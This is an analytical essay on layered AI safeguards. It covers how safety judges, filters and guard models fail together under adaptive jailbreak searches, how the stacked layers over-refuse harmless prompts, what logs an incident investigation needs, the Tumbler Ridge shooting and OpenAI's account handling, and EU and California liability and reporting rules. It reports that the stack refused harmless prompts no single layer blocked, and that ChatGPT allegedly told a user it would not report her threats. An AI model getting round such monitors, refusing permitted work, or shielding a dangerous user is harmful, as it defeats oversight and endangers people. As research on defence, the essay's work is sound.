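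Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same actions, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a database. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%, so their errors had a correlation of about 0.43. The misses of a judge from another developer overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the misses of judges from the same developer did.

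The pattern list alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one judge alone missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the list caught a total of 86 actions that the groups had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. The list worked poorly outside the subjects it covered, missing 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems. Extra rules cut the list's misses by a fifth, but the list and judges together caught no more actions than before because the judges already caught everything the new rules added.

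These results come from fixed examples. An attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them, so the combination may be much weaker in practice than its low overlap suggests.

The results also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer without blocking them. It missed 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Counting them as caught also shrinks the figure of 86 against 22 to 31 against 21. Fallback raises the same problem. If Fable hands a dangerous request to Opus and Opus answers it badly, a developer has to decide whether the classifier stopped the attack, and should publish that rule with the score.

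### Seven safeguards tested together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) is the most thorough public measurement of this problem for jailbreaks. It tests seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, two small open models from 2023, against automated attack searches that adapt to each safeguard. The safeguards were a guard model (a separate safety classifier), two probes, two text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of a prompt.

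They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- how often attacks tailored to each safeguard succeed on the same harmful requests
- how often the safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula for two layers describes
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole assembled stack.

A developer can't infer one of these from another, because two safeguards may each be beatable on a given request, but only by prompts that the other would catch.

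To get a baseline for how often attacks succeed on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded each time. The results correlated at 0.620, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards was distinguishably above that baseline. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association among the pairs that didn't include the guard model. The safeguards are clearly not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to think any particular two share a special weakness.

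The comparison on identical prompts was less informative because several safeguards had almost no effect. One filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so the perfect correlation between their failures is uninformative. A high block count can also be very weak evidence of protection. On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely reduced harm, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

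Only the guard model made a large difference. On Vicuna it cut the success rate from 0.74 to 0.03, so credit by removal would give it 71 points. But a second kind of automated attacker, with about one-thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 0.22 of the time with no safeguard and 0.19 of the time against the guard model, so the guard model's credit against this attacker is only about 3 points. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the searches against safeguards started from prompts that had already been tried on the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of the second attacker's attempts against the guard model failed, but this is weak evidence for the guard model because about 78% failed without it. A layer's share of the protection therefore depends on who is attacking.

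### Refusals that no single layer causes

Testing the safeguards separately also made the combination look more effective than it was. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks, while their individual results predicted 47%. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five cut the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

False positives were worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard alone on 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard refused 60 of them, which predicted a refusal rate of 0.60 for the full stack. The measured rate was 0.83, because the stack also refused 23 prompts that every safeguard had allowed individually. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so the other layers receive different text than they did when tested alone.

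Checking each layer separately would not reveal the cause of these 23 refusals, because every layer would pass. An investigator would have to start with the complete stack and remove layers one at a time, then in pairs. Seven layers require 7 single removals and 21 pairs, which is manageable for one refusal but a lot of work for thousands.

The system prompt left the success rate of the first attack essentially unchanged, but it raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 0.08 with no safeguard to 0.39. A developer that measured only blocked attacks would miss most of the system prompt's effect.

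### How far the results carry to production

These rates can't be assumed to hold for Fable or GPT-6 Astra, because the experiment used small, old models, single prompts without a conversation, and one set of harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed say it does not establish the same pattern for frontier models or proprietary safeguards. Production classifiers are also trained for a few narrow subjects and have withstood much longer attacks. Anthropic found less overlap between a probe and a large external classifier than between two external classifiers, so some production layers may complement each other better than the seven in this experiment did.

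The method may not work on the strongest systems, because developers can't measure the correlation between failures if one of the safeguards almost never fails. For example, red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final classifier system, which is too few to tell whether the probe and the classifier tend to fail together. Developers could test weakened versions, such as ones with higher thresholds, but the failures might overlap differently at the real settings.

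The formula for two layers applies to any system, as does the warning against predicting a stack's performance from separate tests of its parts. Production stacks often change what later layers receive, as when Anthropic adds instructions to the system prompt or sends a request to another model, so they could produce similar interactions. Outsiders usually can't switch off one layer at a time, so the size of these interactions is unknown.

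### What a developer has to log

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. One obstacle is practical: a record that says only "blocked" or "allowed" can't support any of the calculations above. Consider a hypothetical record of a wrongful refusal, where the developer later reran the question through the layers that had not acted:

| Layer | Version | Score | Threshold | Live decision | Decision when rerun |
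|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Block | Block |
| Refusal training | Model of 3 May | None | None | Did not run | Answer |
| Exchange classifier | 2.7 | 0.11, when rerun | 0.30 | Did not run | Allow |

The filter alone was responsible for the refusal, with a degree of 1. But if the developer chose the threshold of 0.30 to create a safety margin, the filter worked as intended. Retraining it might then help a little, but the refusal came mainly from the choice of threshold, which a log without scores would not have shown.

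Scores matter even more in a system that blends them. If a probe gives a harmless request 2 and a classifier gives it 1, Anthropic's weights produce 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.55. With a threshold of 0, the system blocks the request. It would allow the request if the probe scored it below about −0.8, or if the classifier scored it below about −2.4. The probe's score needs the smaller correction, which you couldn't work out from a record of the final decision alone.

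To attribute a failure, a developer should record for each request:

- every layer's score, threshold and decision, including layers that allowed the request or only came close to blocking it
- which layers did not run, and why
- the exact version of each classifier, written policy and model that handled the request
- the account's settings, such as verified access or a stricter refusal boundary
- any change a layer made to the text, so that investigators know what the next layer saw
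- what the user finally received, whether an answer, a refusal or a fallback.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for much the same material in broader terms, including activity logs, system documentation with a change history, and information about the tools an agent used. It also notes that developers may have information that others reporting an incident lack.

Records need to include the model version that responded as well as the one requested. In Yang's study, an unrequested version of a model answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field naming the model that responded. The substitute handled 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another. Without that field, anyone comparing the collections might have mistaken a change of model for a difference in difficulty.

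Rerunning a request later is useful but can't fully replace a live record. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with settings meant to produce identical answers, and 6.3% of the answers differed. A rerun also needs the original text and the old versions of the safeguards, which a developer may have deleted. Scores stored without the text are much less sensitive and take little space. At 200 bytes each, records of a million requests would fill 200 megabytes. These scores could allow some attribution even for customers who don't want the developer to store their prompts. The developer should keep the scores hidden from users, since they would help an attacker.

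To test layers that didn't run because an earlier one blocked the request, the developer can send a sample of blocked requests through the rest of the stack without showing anyone the result. Blocks are rare, so this requires little computation. But the developer has to let the model answer requests that may be dangerous, in an isolated system that discards the answers after scoring them.

A log can't help measure a safeguard's failure if the same fault disables both. Constantin reports that one internal flag switched off both Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers and the logging for 133 million contractor exchanges. The company later had to screen the raw transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the remaining 62. This is reassuring about the harm, but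 a newer model's judgment doesn't show what the missing classifiers would have blocked. A separate system that counted requests and classifier scores could have raised an alarm as soon as the totals differed.

Checking claims about absent safeguards also requires logs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic responds to incidents in outside organisations' test environments and asks everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Anthropic also said that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in three incidents. In a letter published by his office, US Representative Casar objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs.

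The claim is plausible because Anthropic's cyber classifiers flag most attempts to write exploits. An independent examiner could test it by running the recorded conversations through the classifiers in production at the time and noting the first step at which each would have blocked the model. If the earliest block came after the model had broken into another system, the safeguards would have limited the incident but not prevented it.

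## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and European product liability: who answers for which layer

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged her ChatGPT account for violent content, and the company had closed it without telling the police. The detection layer had worked, so any failure lay mainly in the steps that followed.

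### What OpenAI has confirmed

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer the case to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

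The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary also listed what OpenAI had changed or would change. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The referral criteria are more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

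She dated part of this work to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. If it adopted them in November and still had the conversations, reviewing them again would have left about three months to call the police before the shooting. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister later asked for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

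### What the plaintiffs allege

Victims, relatives, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. No court has yet ruled on whether their allegations are true.

The plaintiffs' most serious allegation concerns the human review. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. His statement leaves open whether some investigators recommended a referral. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal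 report that about a dozen employees debated a referral. Staff therefore probably disagreed, but it is much less clear who made the decision and why.

The plaintiffs also quote the conversations, which a judge ordered released in December with narrow redactions. They allege that in spring 2025 the user wrote that she thought about committing a mass-casualty attack. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Barbie with a body count’* that in another exchange she said she would attack a shopping mall in Edmonton, and ChatGPT replied that it would not turn her in. Johnson dates a conversation about how people would remember her to six months before the shooting. This was after the ban, so she presumably used the second account.

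OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively. It told the court that none of the shooter's messages mentioned the school, and that in the full version of the quoted conversation ChatGPT refused to engage and urged her to get help immediately, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

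Both versions of events could be accurate, since a model can refuse 1,800 times and still give some terrible answers. The refusals also weaken OpenAI's position in one respect, because each was a sign that something might be wrong, and cross-request monitoring is meant to add up such signs. If several hundred of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had a good chance to notice that account.

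In a later filing, the plaintiffs say that her chats showed numerous "threat enhancers" that the FBI uses, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. mass shooter displayed 'threat enhancers' used by FBI* (2026). Any that appeared before the ban are evidence that OpenAI misjudged the case in June. Later ones are relevant only to its failure to find the second account.

### Changing one step at a time

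If the automated system had missed the account in June, OpenAI would have had nothing to review, the user would probably have kept her first account, and the shooting would very likely have happened anyway. The system did detect the account, but this made little difference because it led only to a ban, which she got around. Earlier detection might not have helped either, since reviewers would have applied the same referral criteria in the spring.

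Those criteria mattered a great deal. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same account today is strong evidence that a looser rule would have led to a call to the police. It is much harder to say what the police would have done. British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported. For that to be true, the police would have had to investigate, find grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later, such as removing guns or getting her into treatment. With chances of 80%, 40% and 50% for these three steps, the call would have prevented the shooting with probability

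0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16.

With 95%, 70% and 80%, the result is 53%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither is absurd. "Could have prevented" is true with either set, but plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that their version is more likely than not, so 53% would be enough and 16% would not.

The best evidence for narrowing that range is in Canada, where records of how the RCMP handled similar tips in 2025 would show how often it visited people and on what grounds it took their guns. OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

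The ban stopped ChatGPT from answering her for a time, but it also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor the one account it knew was dangerous. If OpenAI had left the account open and watched it closely, reviewers might have seen the later conversations and referred them. But the company would have been knowingly serving someone who wrote about mass murder, and might still have failed to recognise when to act. OpenAI could have avoided this choice by both banning the account and making a referral.

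Blocking the second account might not have stopped the user from talking to a chatbot, because she could have switched to another AI model in June. According to OpenAI, she disliked ChatGPT's updates in the autumn of 2025 and said she would use another model, and her use then fell by more than 90%. Recognising the account might have helped more than blocking it, because a banned user who came back to discuss the same subject would have given the reviewers a much stronger case for calling the police. Whether they would have called depends on the criteria in force at the time.

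A looser rule would also lead to many more reports about people who were never going to attack anyone, which is easy to overlook after a shooting. In a hypothetical year, reviewers see 10,000 violent accounts, five of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 100 accounts to the police, including two of the five. A looser one refers 2,000, including four. Under the looser rule, the police receive 1,900 more reports and learn of two more attackers, or 950 extra reports for each. Most of the other people reported would be novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, some of whom would get a visit from armed officers.

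Outsiders can't tell whether the real numbers are better or worse than these. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favoured making companies more open about their practices over having them report more people to the police. The two are compatible, and more openness would help a government judge how much reporting it wants. Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols by April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but the public still doesn't know how many accounts OpenAI reviews or refers.

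### From a duty to warn to a defective product

OpenAI's main legal defence is that it had no duty to call the police. California requires psychotherapists to protect a reasonably identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that it has no such relationship with its users, and that the user named neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. If the court accepts this, the plaintiffs could lose their failure-to-warn claim even if a call would have prevented the shooting.

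The first seven lawsuits also include a product liability claim, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Such a claim is about whether ChatGPT was unsafe as a product, so it depends less on what OpenAI's staff owed to strangers in Canada.

The European Union has just made claims of this kind easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It doesn't apply to the Tumbler Ridge cases, which concern an older product and a shooting outside Europe. A model released in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably stays under the previous 1985 rules until OpenAI substantially modifies it. Courts will have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications.

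Under the directive, a victim must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Damage includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It doesn't include lost working time, so a biologist delayed by wrongful refusals has no claim.

The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Software can also be a component, and the component's maker is liable if a defect in it made the whole product defective.

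A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. A safety classifier closely fits the description of a product meant to prevent damage, but its failure is only one factor. A vendor that discloses a 1% miss rate when selling a classifier could argue that nobody was entitled to expect perfection.

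A developer that hosts its model can't escape liability by showing that a software defect appeared after release, because it can still update the model. The developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This may be hard to argue about jailbreaks, since developers say they expect some to exist, though they don't know which ones.

No court has settled whether a chatbot's bad advice can make it a defective product under the new directive. In 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed health tip did not make the newspaper defective, even though the tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is just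 information. But the directive expressly includes AI systems, so the better view is probably that the defect lies in the system that produced the advice and failed to stop it.

### One bad answer and three companies

Suppose a company sells the public a home-repair assistant, using a model from one developer and a safety classifier from a separate vendor. A customer asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the model generates advice to mix two products that together give off a poisonous gas. The classifier scores the answer 0.40. The vendor recommends blocking anything above 0.30, but the company has raised the threshold to 0.50 because customers complained about refusals, so the answer is shown. The customer follows the advice and suffers an injury for which the compensation is €40,000.

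She can sue the application company without knowing which layer failed. It is the manufacturer of the finished assistant, and an assistant that recommends poisonous gas for a blocked drain is fairly obviously unsafe. To hold the developer or the vendor liable, she has to show that its particular component was defective:

| Company | Role under the directive | What the customer must show | Its best defence |
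|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | Manufacturer of the product | The assistant as a whole was defective | The advice was information, not a product |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | The model was defective and made the assistant defective | The model was safe when used with a working filter, as its instructions required |
| Classifier vendor | Manufacturer of a component | The classifier was defective and made the assistant defective | The defect came from the application company's choice of threshold |

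The vendor's defence is strong because a component's maker is not liable for a defect due to the larger product's design, and the classifier would have blocked the answer at the recommended setting. The developer's position is weaker because a court might find that a model shouldn't give this advice even without a filter.

At first, the customer has seen only the question and the answer, while the score and the threshold are in the companies' records. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. If the application company keeps the logs, as the AI developer's customer does in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, it would have to produce them.

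If nobody recorded the scores, the company has none to disclose, but the customer can rely on another presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite any disclosure, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This could help considerably in a country such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact, not just find it probable. Separately, once she has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect, such as poisoning when the defect is advice to mix dangerous chemicals.

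If the court finds both the application company and the developer liable, they are jointly liable, and the claimant can collect the full €40,000 from either. National law determines how they divide it. If the application company's share is 75% and it pays the full amount, it can recover €10,000 from the developer. If the application company is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay all €40,000. A developer therefore has a financial reason to check how its customers configure their safeguards.

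The formal tests of responsibility could help a judge decide how much each company pays, but they don't affect what the customer receives. The companies' contracts with each other don't affect it either, because they can't limit a company's liability to the customer. An application company can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software supplier, but the customer could still sue the supplier.

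The case becomes harder if the customer deliberately uses the answer to poison a neighbour. Someone else's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a company's liability. But the neighbour would have to link the injury to the defect, and the companies would argue that the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine.

If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in Europe, the directive would apply to some layers much more easily than others. A victim could argue that the chatbot's answers, or the software that failed to recognise a banned user, were defective. The staff's decision not to call the police, which was the step most likely to have changed the outcome, is not software, so the victim would probably have to rely on national negligence law.

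### When a developer has to report an incident

Lawsuits can take years, but the EU and California also require some developers to report serious incidents within days. Under the EU's AI Act, these are the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. The two use very different causal language:

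| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | One death is enough; also serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | Mainly harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Link to the model | The model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", or the developer reasonably suspects that it did | The model must "materially contribute" through listed conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
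| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 10 days for a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| First recipient | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |

SB 53 also covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model, even if fewer than 50 people are harmed. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if the model has not hurt anyone.

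On the known facts, the Tumbler Ridge shooting falls outside California's SB 53. The shooter killed eight people and injured about two dozen, but nobody alleges that ChatGPT did any of the things on the law's list. If the same events had happened in France, OpenAI would have had to consider whether ChatGPT had indirectly led to the deaths. If the chatbot encouraged a future killer for months, as the plaintiffs say, a reasonable suspicion that it had seems hard to deny. If it refused her and urged her to get help, as OpenAI says, the company could conclude that it had nothing to report. The looser European wording covers more cases, but it also leaves the developer to make the first judgment about its own role.

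The required contents also differ. Under the Code, a developer should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. An investigator would need a record close to this to tell the layers apart. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

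Even if both sets of rules had been in force in June 2025, neither would have required OpenAI to call the police. The EU's duty begins only after a serious incident, and California's 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet its narrow definition. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves without a duty to report violent threats. A law imposing such a duty would have to specify how credible and imminent a threat must be before a company has to report it, a threshold OpenAI had set for itself.
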